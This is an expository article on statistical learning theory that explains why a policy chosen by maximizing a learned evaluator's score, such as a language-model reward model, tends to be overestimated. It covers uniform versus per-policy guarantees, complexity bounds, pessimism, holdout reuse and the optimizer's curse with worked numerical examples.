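# Uniform versus per-policy guarantees when optimizing against a learned evaluator

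## Two guarantees for a score that will be optimized

A learned evaluator is a function fitted to data that estimates how good a decision, or a rule for making decisions, would be. People use evaluators when observing the real outcome of every option would be slow, expensive or impossible. Companies that train language models use them to score answers. Hospitals, firms and governments use them to predict the effects of new ways to assign treatments, offers or benefits. They then usually search for the option with the highest score.

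An evaluator can be accurate for each option considered on its own and still be badly wrong about the option that scores highest. Statistical learning theory explains this by distinguishing a per-policy guarantee, which covers one decision rule at a time, from a uniform guarantee, which covers all the rules in the search at once.

### Policies, true values and evaluators

A policy π is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action or response in each situation. For example, a policy can select a medical treatment based on a patient's age, weight and medical history (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018, *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*). A language model is also a policy, because for each prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y.

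The true value of a policy, J(π), is the expected real outcome of following it. The application determines what counts as the outcome. For language models, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a suite of software tests.

Historical data don't directly show J(π) for a policy that nobody has tried. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the data contain only the outcome of the action taken, not the outcomes that other actions would have had. The evaluator therefore produces an estimate, Ĵ(π). Estimating the value of one policy from data collected under another is called off-policy evaluation. The reference policy, π_ref, is the policy that produced the data or from which optimization starts.

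For language models the evaluator is often a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Its training data are comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

Pr(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

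Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the negative logarithm of this probability over all the comparisons. The formula uses only gaps, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. Saying that Ĵ(π) is close to J(π) therefore assumes that someone has put the two on a common scale.

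Preference data are noisy and often come from language models acting as judges, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). Human labelers may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the labelers share this bias, collecting more labels from them reproduces it.

### Searching with a score

The policy class, Π, is the set of policies that a search could return. It can be a short list of candidate rules or every setting of a neural network's parameters. Such searches are now routine in language modeling. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes the use of learned scores both in post-training, where developers adjust a model to raise its scores, and at the time of use, where the scores are used to search, rank and select among candidate answers.

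The simplest search is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference policy, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This procedure defines a new policy that puts more probability on high-scoring responses as N grows. Any single response is at most N times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy.

KL divergence measures how far such a policy π has moved from its starting point π_ref. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses y from the new policy. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and identical policies have a divergence of zero. The usual figure for best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000.

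That figure is only an upper bound, though much of the literature has treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample to exactness is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The formula is nearly right when every response is improbable, which is generally true of long responses. If no response has a probability above p, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)p, so with N = 1,000 and p of one in a billion the error is at most 0.002 nats.

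KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, but not whether it is better. That depends on how well the evaluator tracks true value in the region the search has reached.

### The place of "for every policy"

Both guarantees bound the estimate's error by ε, except with a small probability δ over the random draw of the evaluator's data.

Per-policy guarantee: for every π in Π, Pr( |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

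Uniform guarantee: Pr( for every π in Π, |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The two guarantees differ only in the position of "for every π in Π", which is outside the probability in the per-policy guarantee and inside it in the uniform one. The per-policy guarantee applies when someone chooses a policy before the data arrive. Most datasets will then give a good estimate of that policy, but a few will not, and which ones fail depends on the policy. For the one dataset the analyst has, the bound is therefore true of only some of the functions in the class, as Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi point out in a tutorial on statistical learning theory, and the per-policy guarantee does not identify which ones.

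This gap matters when we maximize the score. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π). The policy π̂ can have the highest estimate because its true value is high or because its error is large and positive. Among policies with similar true values, the error determines which one has the highest estimate. Because we choose π̂ using the same data that produced the errors, a guarantee for policies fixed before the data are collected does not apply to it.

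*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) makes this point about averages in general, not just policies. The average of a fixed function over a random sample stays close to its expected value, but this stops being true once the choice of function may depend on the sample. The tutorial by Bousquet and colleagues gives an extreme case, a classifier that copies the correct label for every example in the sample and gives the wrong label everywhere else. Its measured error is zero, but its true error is 100% if no single example carries noticeable weight.

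A uniform guarantee does cover π̂, however the analyst found it, because π̂ is a member of Π. This is why Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, set out to evaluate all policies in a class simultaneously. Most earlier work on off-policy evaluation dealt with a fixed target policy, and its results give no useful bound for a policy learned from the same data. The uniform guarantee also limits regret to 2ε, where regret is the true value of the best policy in the class (or of some other named comparator policy) minus that of the chosen policy.

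### A thousand policies of equal value

Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true value of 0.5, meaning they succeed half the time. An analyst runs 100 independent trials of each policy and uses the share of successes to estimate its value. All the policies have data and the estimates are unbiased, so the only source of error is chance.

Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, puts a limit on that luck. For the average of n independent results between 0 and 1, with a common expected value, the probability of landing more than ε away from that value is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With n = 100 and a failure probability of 5%, the radius is

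ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 200 ) = 0.136.

For any one policy chosen in advance, the estimate is within 0.136 of the true value with at least 95% probability.

Among 1,000 policies, about seven estimates will fall outside this radius. (The inequality would allow 50, but it is conservative, and the exact chance for a single policy is about 0.7%.) The top estimate will be near 0.66. If the analyst picks that policy and attaches the usual radius, the reported range runs from about 0.52 to 0.80 and excludes the true value, 0.5. If the exercise were repeated many times, the "95%" interval around the winner would miss the true value about 96% of the time. The per-policy guarantee still holds for each of the 1,000 policies, but it does not cover a policy chosen because it scored highest.

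To get a radius that holds for all 1,000 at once, add up the separate chances of failure. The probability that at least one estimate misses by more than ε is at most 1,000 × 2 exp(−2nε²), an instance of the bound for finite classes that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) derive in *Understanding Machine Learning*. Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √( ln(2,000/0.05) / 200 ) = 0.230.

The winner's range now runs from about 0.43 to 0.89, which is wide but contains the true value. Reducing the uniform radius back to 0.136 would take 288 trials of each policy instead of 100.

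Regret is zero here because all the policies are equally good. The harm is that the selected policy scores 0.66 when its true value is 0.5. Selection can also miss a better policy. If one of the policies had a true value of 0.55, it would get the highest score fewer than three times in 100, because some weaker policy would score around 0.66 by luck alone.

### Random error and systematic error

Fresh data for the chosen policy expose this kind of random error. If the analyst runs the winner for another 100 trials, the radius of 0.136 applies to the new estimate, because the policy was fixed before the new data arrived. The new estimate will probably be near 0.5, and the chance of seeing 0.66 or more again is about one in a thousand.

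Dwork and colleagues note that the textbook advice is to collect fresh samples, and that doing so uses up data. An analyst who makes m successive choices and splits the data so that each choice has its own untouched portion has, on average, one m-th of the data for each. Once a result influences the next choice, the data behind it have become part of the search and are no longer fresh.

Systematic error arises when the evaluator is wrong in a consistent direction about some kind of behavior, typically because its data contain little or nothing about that behavior. Suppose a reward model gives scores from 0 to 1, and the reference policy gives a particular wrong answer once in 10,000 responses. The reward model scores this answer 1, though its true reward is 0, and scores every other response correctly and below 1. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error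 on responses from the reference policy, which here is only 0.0001. For a policy that always gives the wrong answer, the reward model overestimates the reward by 1, the largest possible error. Best-of-N returns the wrong answer about 0.1% of the time with N = 10 and about 9.5% of the time with N = 1,000.

Scoring the answer again does not help, since the reward model returns the same number. More comparisons from the reference policy help slowly, because the answer turns up once in 10,000 responses, and they do not help at all if the reference policy never gives the answer. The relevant property is coverage, which is how well the data represent what a given policy does. It is measured by ratios of the policy's probabilities to those of the data.

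A standard defense is to split the data, fitting one predictive model to choose the policy and a second, on separate records, to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can fail because the two models can share a bias, even though the split makes their random errors independent. The paper identifies two sources of this bias.

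- A model of too simple a form stays biased even with unlimited data. It can fit the historical records very closely and still mispredict what happens under a different policy.
- A flexible model needs regularization, a penalty that keeps it from fitting noise. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias can be small and stable on the historical data and become large once a new policy moves decisions into the thinly covered region.

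The reliable remedy is evidence about the chosen policy's own behavior. The direct way to get it is to run the policy and record what happens, which reveals an overestimate from either cause. Held-out historical records can also work if the old policy sometimes took the same actions and the analyst knows how likely it was to take them.

The two causes therefore need different fixes. Widening the radius from 0.136 to 0.230 accounts for the number of policies searched, which was enough in the example because every policy had 100 trials of its own. Accounting for the number of policies does not correct an evaluator's errors about behavior missing from its data.

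### Theorems, experiments and records from practice

Evidence on these questions comes from mathematics, controlled experiments and real-world evaluations. Theorems can establish how much data or coverage a guarantee requires under stated assumptions, and many concern the worst case. Huang and colleagues, for instance, prove that for any method of selecting responses, there are a true reward and a reward model on which the method loses a certain amount. How closely a reward model in actual use resembles that case has to be measured.

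Experiments measure true value during the search by using setups where it is easy to observe. On tasks such as school mathematics, experimenters can check outputs against the correct answer. For open-ended tasks, they often treat the score from a large "gold" reward model as the true value and train a smaller model to imitate it. Either design can reveal reward overoptimization, in which the evaluator's score keeps rising while true value falls. However, a gold reward model is itself a learned evaluator, so results obtained with one apply to human judgment only to the extent that the model resembles human judgment.

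Records from practice show which estimates people relied on and, in the better-documented cases, what happened next. They are the weakest evidence about causes, because practitioners seldom learn the true values of the policies they rejected, and an estimate that proved too high may have been inflated by luck, poor coverage or both.

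## Theorems on searching a whole class of policies

A short calculation relates regret to the evaluator's errors at two policies, and only one of those errors requires a guarantee over the whole class.

### The regret inequality

Let π* be the policy in Π with the highest true value and π̂ the policy with the highest estimate. Adding and subtracting both estimates splits the regret into three brackets:

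J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher estimate than π̂. Dropping it gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

Regret is therefore at most the underestimate of the best policy plus the overestimate of the chosen one. Neither can exceed the largest error in the class, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 × max over π in Π of |Ĵ(π) − J(π)|.

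Yin and colleagues use this inequality for policies, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) derive the same one for classifiers in *Statistical Learning Theory*. Suppose the best policy has a true value of 0.60 and an estimate of 0.57, while a weaker policy has a true value of 0.45 and an estimate of 0.58. The search picks the weaker policy, so the regret is 0.15. The estimates are off by 0.03 and 0.13, so the inequality allows a regret of up to 0.16.

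A per-policy guarantee is enough for the estimate of π* because the true values alone determine which policy is π*, even if nobody knows in advance which one it is. The choice of π̂ depends on the data, so bounding its overestimate requires a stronger guarantee, such as a uniform one.

### What a finite class costs

The radius of 0.230 for 1,000 equally good policies came from adding up the separate chances of failure, a step called the union bound. For any finite class whose estimates are unbiased averages of n independent results between 0 and 1, the same step gives a radius of

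ε = √( (ln|Π| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The number of results required per policy grows only with the logarithm of the class size. To reach ε = 0.1 with a failure probability of 5%, a single policy requires 185 results, 1,000 policies require 530 each, and a million policies require 876 each. Every further 1,000-fold increase in class size adds about 345 results per policy.

If every policy has its own trials, the total number of trials is n times the number of policies. If the same records can score every policy, n records are enough. The bound holds in both cases because it does not require the errors of different policies to be independent.

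With two actions and 100 distinct situations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and the formula requires 3,651 results. The logarithm of the class size grows in proportion to the number of situations, which is manageable for 100 types of patient but not for all the prompts people might type into a language model.

These figures account only for random error. A systematic error of up to b for some policies in the class would widen the radius to ε + b.

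### Infinite classes

Even the rules with a single adjustable threshold form an infinite class, so ln|Π| is infinite and gives no useful bound. Other measures of complexity replace it. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) describes the result as an extra term that appears when a pointwise bound is made uniform.

**VC dimension**, a measure named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, applies to classifiers, which are policies that choose between two labels. A classifier's true value is its accuracy. For example, a rule might label every patient older than c as high-risk. The cutoff c can take infinitely many values, but on n patients of different ages these rules produce only n + 1 different sets of labels. Rules that agree on all n patients have the same estimate, so it makes sense to count sets of labels instead of rules.

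Rules that agree on the sample can still differ in true accuracy. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by imagining a second sample of the same size. If a rule's measured accuracy is far from its true accuracy, the measured accuracy will probably also be far from the rule's accuracy on the second sample. Comparing the two samples involves only 2n records, so rules that agree on all of them count as one policy and the union bound applies again. With n = 1,000, the infinitely many age rules count as 2,001 policies, and the logarithm of 2,001 is 7.6.

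The VC dimension d is the largest number of records that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the age rules, since no threshold labels the younger of two patients high-risk and the older one low-risk. A class of dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d sets of labels on n records once n is at least d. With probability at least 1 − δ,

largest error ≤ C √( (d ln(2en/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

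where C is a constant that varies between versions of the theorem.

**Covering numbers.** These suit policies with continuous settings. Let N(α) be the length of the shortest list of policies such that every policy in Π has a neighbor on the list whose score differs by at most α on every possible record. Moving from a policy to its neighbor then changes both the estimate and the true value by at most α. Applying the union bound to the list gives

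largest error ≤ 2α + √( (ln N(α) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Suppose a policy has k parameters between 0 and 1, and its score changes by at most L times the largest change in any parameter. Then a grid of roughly (L/2α)^k policies is enough to match any policy's score to within α. The logarithm of that number is proportional to k, so the penalty for searching the whole class depends mainly on the number of parameters and only weakly on the precision α.

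**Rademacher complexity.** This measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Let sᵢ(π) be the score of policy π on record i, and let σᵢ be +1 or −1 according to a coin toss. Then

R = E[ max over π of (1/n) Σ σᵢ sᵢ(π) ],

and with probability at least 1 − δ every policy in the class satisfies

Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≤ 2R + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

A single policy has R = 0. If scores are 0 or 1 and the class can produce every pattern of scores, R is 1/2 and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information. Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity takes the distribution of the data into account, and according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf it usually gives much sharper bounds. They also report a common criticism of the whole approach, which is that the worst-behaved member of the class determines the bound, even though natural learning methods don't tend to pick that member.

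### Overestimates and underestimates

The factor of two in the regret inequality treats errors in both directions alike. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, separate them. Their Theorem 1, in the notation used here, is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min over π of { [J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] } + max over π of { Ĵ(π) − J(π) }.

The minimum is small if the class contains at least one good policy that the evaluator does not underrate by much, but the maximum is small only if the evaluator overrates no policy by much. Underrating many mediocre policies does no harm, while overrating even one of them can lead to a bad choice.

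The proof needs only the fact that π̂ has the highest estimate. For any policy π, Ĵ(π) ≤ Ĵ(π̂), and so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The minimum term comes from writing J(π*) − Ĵ(π) as [J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] and choosing the π that makes this sum smallest. The maximum term comes from bounding the overestimate of π̂ by the largest in the class. The argument doesn't use probability, so the theorem applies to both random and systematic errors.

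An example with two options shows that the bound is tight. Suppose their true values are 0 and 1, the evaluator scores both at 1, and the tie goes to the option worth 0. The regret is then 1. On the other side of the inequality, the minimum is 0, because the evaluator scores the better option correctly, and the largest overestimate is 1, so the sum is also 1. If the evaluator instead scores the worthless option at 1.01, there is no tie, and both sides still equal 1. In general, the two sides differ by the largest overestimate in the class minus the overestimate of the chosen policy.

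The theorem requires a bound over the whole class only for overestimates, because a per-policy bound on the underestimate of one good policy is enough. In an example with 1,000 policies and 100 trials each, each of these two bounds has a failure probability of at most 2.5%. With at least 95% probability, the best policy is then underestimated by at most 0.136 and no policy is overestimated by more than 0.230, so the regret is at most 0.366. Doubling the two-sided uniform radius gives a looser regret bound of 0.460.

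In an example from Buckman and colleagues, one action succeeds 99% of the time, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. Each of 999 other actions succeeds 1% of the time, and the data contain one trial of each. The good action's estimated success rate is very accurate but almost certainly slightly below 1. There is about a 99.996% chance that at least one bad action succeeded in its only trial and so has an estimate of exactly 1. Choosing the highest estimate therefore nearly always selects a bad action. All the estimates are unbiased, so the cause is random error, made severe by having only one trial of each bad action. Ranking the actions by lower confidence bounds would avoid the mistake.

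Buckman and colleagues expect real problems to resemble this one. They argue that bad policies usually far outnumber good ones and that data are too scarce to estimate the value of most policies precisely. A search will then probably overrate several policies and select one of them, which will probably be bad. This argument about typical problems is not a theorem, but they point to the overestimation that researchers have often observed on reinforcement-learning benchmarks.

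### Is a uniform guarantee necessary?

Whether a search can succeed without a uniform guarantee depends on how many problems it has to succeed on.

For classifiers with two labels, uniformity is necessary if the search must work for every possible distribution of data. Ben-David (2015), in *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, states that choosing the classifier with the best accuracy on the sample learns reliably if and only if uniform convergence holds. Uniform convergence means that the largest error in estimating accuracy across the class shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Under a technical condition on the class, it holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

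Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found a condition that applies to one distribution at a time, a result that *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection* (2018) dates to 1991. The condition requires only one-sided uniform convergence, which for policies means that the largest overestimate must shrink to zero, while underestimates may persist. Overestimates are also the errors that cause the harm in Buckman and colleagues' theorem.

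Surveys often simplify the result. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, for example, state it for errors in both directions and for ordinary consistency, in which the value of the chosen policy approaches the best in the class. The precise version concerns a stronger property called strict consistency, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) explain in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. Strict consistency requires that, for every level c, the highest estimate among the policies whose true value is at most c approaches the highest true value among those policies.

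Vapnik added the strictness to exclude trivial cases. For example, if a class of policies, however badly evaluated, gains one policy that outscores all the others on every possible record, the search always picks the new policy. That policy is in fact the best, so the evaluator's errors on the others don't affect the choice.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then give a nontrivial example. The task is to find the center of a set of points in a high-dimensional space, when each record reveals each coordinate of a point with probability one half. The loss of a guess is its distance from the point, counting only the revealed coordinates. Suppose all the points lie at the origin, so the correct guess has zero loss. With ten records and more than 1,024 coordinates, the chance is above 63% that at least one coordinate appears in none of the records. A guess one unit from the origin along that coordinate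 has a measured loss of zero, but its true loss is 0.5 because a new record reveals the coordinate half the time.

With infinitely many coordinates, such a guess exists for any finite number of records. The largest error therefore never shrinks, and minimizing the measured loss can return a bad answer no matter how much data there is.

The problem becomes learnable if the searcher adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the origin. The bad guess now has a measured loss of λ/2 and the origin still has zero, so the search returns the origin. The evaluator's error on the bad guess is unchanged, but it no longer affects the choice.

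The penalty also works when the answer lies elsewhere. If the penalized loss is convex and changes by at most L per unit of distance, replacing one of the m records changes the chosen guess's loss on any new record by at most 4L²/(λm). This property, called stability, limits the expected regret on the penalized problem to the same amount, regardless of the number of coordinates. Reducing λ at a suitable rate as m grows also solves the original problem.

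The example does not contradict Vapnik's theorem, because its search is consistent but not strictly consistent. If one removes the guesses near the origin, the estimates of the remaining ones are misleading. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that, in Vapnik's general setting, a problem is learnable exactly when there is a stable rule that comes close to optimizing the measured score. The guarantee then depends on the search procedure instead of the class, so anyone who relies on it must show that the procedure is stable. Stability is far from guaranteed for an optimizer that maximizes the score without a penalty.

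Neural networks can be flexible enough to fit random labels and still predict well on new data, so bounds based on the whole class explain little about their performance. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases in which uniform bounds fail even when they cover only the classifiers that training actually produces. The cases include linear classifiers and neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the measured error. Even when the set is further limited to classifiers whose true error is below a small ε, the two-sided uniform bound is larger than 1 − ε, which is close to the worst possible error rate.

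Every classifier in the set has a true error below ε, so no sample can make its accuracy look better than it is by more than ε. A gap close to 1 can arise only if a good classifier does badly on some sample, so that its accuracy is underestimated. The construction therefore counts against the two-sided requirement but not the one-sided one.

Later work narrows the result further. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, adds that uniform bounds may still work when gradient descent includes explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the result does not conflict with the classical theorems, because uniform convergence can be necessary for learning across all distributions and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

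These results provide limited reassurance when optimizing against a learned evaluator. They cover networks used on the same kind of data they were trained on, but a policy search can move away from the evaluator's training data.

### A fresh holdout, and how it wears out

A holdout, meaning fresh records not used in the search, restores the per-policy guarantee for the chosen policy but does not limit regret. In the example with 1,000 actions, a holdout would show that the chosen action rarely succeeds but would not identify the good one.

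The analyst may then test another policy on the same holdout, and the result may suggest a third. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) surveys the mathematics of such reuse, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues helped begin to study. If the analyst fixes k questions in advance and the holdout has n records, the largest error is of order √(ln k / n), by the usual union bound. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the error can reach order √(k/n).

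Suppose each record has a label and many yes-or-no features, all random, so no feature predicts the label. An analyst uses the holdout to measure how often each feature matches the label. She keeps the features that match more than half the time, lets them vote on each prediction, and measures the accuracy of the vote on the same holdout. In Smith's account, the measured accuracy is at least 55% when there is one feature for every ten records, and at least 67% when there are as many features as records. The true accuracy is 50% in both cases. The measured accuracy is higher because each kept feature happened to match the label more than half the time on these particular records, and the vote combines those small chance advantages.

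Adding random noise to the answers works better than giving each question its own portion of the data. The noise limits how much an answer reveals about any single record, which makes it harder to choose later questions that exploit chance patterns in the sample. The table compares the approaches for k = 1,000 questions and n = 10,000 records, leaving out constant factors.

| Use of the holdout | Order of the error | k = 1,000, n = 10,000 |
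|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact averages | √(ln k / n) | 0.03 |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | √(k / n) | 0.32 |
| Adaptive questions, separate data for each | √(k ln k / n) | 0.83 |
| Adaptive questions, noisy answers | k^(1/4) / √n | 0.06 |

The figures for adaptive questions allow for an analyst who reacts to every answer. If the analyst adapts in only r rounds, another method achieves an error of order √(r ln k / n). The voting example has two rounds, one for the individual features and one for the vote.

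### Counting the information in the choice

Noise helps because it reduces the information that passes from the data to the analyst's decisions. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn this idea into a bound on the average overestimate of the chosen policy:

E[ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ] ≤ σ √(2I).

Here σ is the scale of the random errors, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice π̂ and the full set of estimates. It measures how much knowing the choice reveals about the estimates, and it is zero if the two are independent. Because the true values are constants, I is also the mutual information between the choice and the errors.

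The bound assumes that each estimate would be correct on average over repeated datasets, so any systematic error has to be added separately. Because the bound limits an average, it doesn't provide the high-probability guarantee of a uniform bound.

Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, give a short proof. Consider only the datasets on which policy π wins. On those datasets the estimates follow a different distribution from their usual one, and the KL divergence D(π) measures the difference. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far the average error can shift for a given divergence. For every λ > 0,

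λ × (average error of π when it wins) ≤ λ²σ²/2 + D(π).

Averaging over the winners, weighted by their probability of winning, turns the left side into λ times the expected overestimate and D(π) into I. Dividing by λ bounds the expected overestimate by λσ²/2 + I/λ. This bound is smallest at λ = √(2I)/σ, where it equals σ√(2I).

The choice of one policy from |Π| contains at most ln|Π| nats of information, so the expected overestimate is at most σ√(2 ln|Π|). If the errors are independent and normal and the true values are equal, the ratio of the expected overestimate to this bound approaches 1 as the number of policies grows. With 1,000 policies and 100 trials each, σ is 0.05 and the bound is 0.186. If every policy succeeds half the time, the actual expected overestimate is about 0.16.

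The choice of policy often carries much less information than ln|Π|. Suppose one of 1,000 policies is so clearly the best that it wins on 99% of datasets, and the others share the remaining 1% equally. The choice then carries about 0.125 nats, and the bound falls from 0.186 to 0.025. In Russo and Zou's simulations with 1,000 options, the overestimate also shrank as the best option's lead grew.

With a fresh holdout, I = 0 because the choice is independent of the holdout's errors. A choice can also depend heavily on the data used to evaluate it without causing bias. If measurements are normal, for instance, sample variances and sample averages are independent, so picking the option whose results vary most leaves the estimate of its average unbiased. Deliberately randomizing the choice also helps, though sometimes only a little. Picking at random from the ten highest of 1,000 estimates reduces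 the bound from 0.186 to 0.152.

For classifiers with VC dimension d, Russo and Zou show that the information I is at most d ln(en/d) when n is at least d. The complexity of the class therefore gives an upper bound on I, though I may be far smaller for a particular search on a particular distribution. The drawback is that I depends on how the choice would vary across datasets the analyst never sees. In one experiment, Russo and Zou estimated I by repeatedly resampling the data.

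The bound's slow growth with the size of the class also depends on the assumption about the tails of the errors. If each error is only known to have a standard deviation of at most σ, the bound of Jiao and colleagues grows with the square root of the number of policies instead of the square root of its logarithm. For 1,000 policies, that is about 32σ instead of 3.7σ.

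## The optimizer's curse: why the chosen option disappoints

Bounds that hold for a whole policy class limit how large the error in the chosen policy's estimate can be. That estimate is also too high on average, even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* and named the effect.

### The theorem and its precursors

Capen, Clapp and Campbell described a related effect in auctions for oil leases in 1971. The bidders all want the same oil, but each makes its own estimate of how much there is. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so winning is a sign of having estimated too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. In 1984, Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler adopted that term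 and showed that an analyst who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect a negative surprise, even without rival bidders.

The theorem holds the true values fixed and assumes that each estimate is unbiased, so that E[Ĵ(π)] = J(π) for every policy. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof:

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π*) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − J(π*).

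The first step holds because no policy has a higher true value than π*, and the second because no policy has a higher estimate than π̂. Since π* does not depend on the data, the last expression averages zero. So the winner's overestimate, on the left, averages at least zero, and more than zero if there is any chance that another policy outscores π*.

The proof requires the evaluator to be unbiased only for π*, and the errors don't have to be normal, independent or equal in size. If the evaluator overrates π* by b on average, the same steps show that it overrates the winner by at least b on average.

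### The size of the effect

Suppose n options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate is then overestimated, on average, by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For two draws a and b, the maximum is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. The first term averages zero and the second averages 1/√π, or about 0.56.

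| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The expected disappointment grows fastest when there are few options. Going from one option to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

Correlated errors reduce the average overestimate. Smith and Winkler mention several plans for developing an oil field that all rely on the same estimate of the oil in place. An error in that estimate raises or lowers every plan's score, so it has less influence on which plan wins than an independent error would. If every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, the figures in the table shrink by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For ten options and a correlation of 0.5, the average overestimate falls from 1.54 to 1.09. The shared error can still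 make the winner's estimate badly wrong on a particular dataset, but it is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

When errors are unequal, selection favors the options that the analyst knows least about. If two equally good options have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the analyst chooses each half the time, but the average overestimate is 0.25 when the choice is the precisely measured option and 2.27 when it is the other. With more than two options, the analyst also chooses the poorly measured ones disproportionately often, as in Buckman and colleagues' example of 999 bad actions with one trial each.

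Real differences in value make the best option more likely to be chosen, which reduces the overestimate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average overestimate was 0.85 with Δ = 0, 0.54 with Δ = 1 and 0.21 with Δ = 2. The chance of picking the best option rose from 33% to 73% and then 92%.

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper printed 0.22 for Δ = 1 and 0.05 for Δ = 2 because of a simulation error. Those numbers match a different quantity, the chosen option's estimated value minus the best option's true value. This difference leaves out the loss from picking a worse option.

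The curse is more severe when a policy consists of many separate choices. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) illustrates this with a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the analyst then picks the better-looking of two actions. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations, the two actions are equally good in each, and every estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. For a policy fixed in advance, the errors largely cancel, and the overall estimate has a standard error of only 0.1. If the analyst instead picks the action with the higher estimate in every situation, that estimate is too high by 0.56 on average, and averaging over situations does not reduce this bias.

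### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with skepticism and combine them with a prior, a distribution describing what true values are plausible before seeing the data. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate has a normal error with variance σ², the posterior mean is

m + [ τ² / (τ² + σ²) ] × ( Ĵ(π) − m ).

This formula pulls noisier estimates more strongly towards m, an adjustment known as shrinkage. Suppose there are ten options, m is zero and both variances are one. The estimates then have a variance of two, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18, while the true value of that option averages 1.09. The formula halves every estimate, which removes the average gap between the highest estimate and the option's true value.

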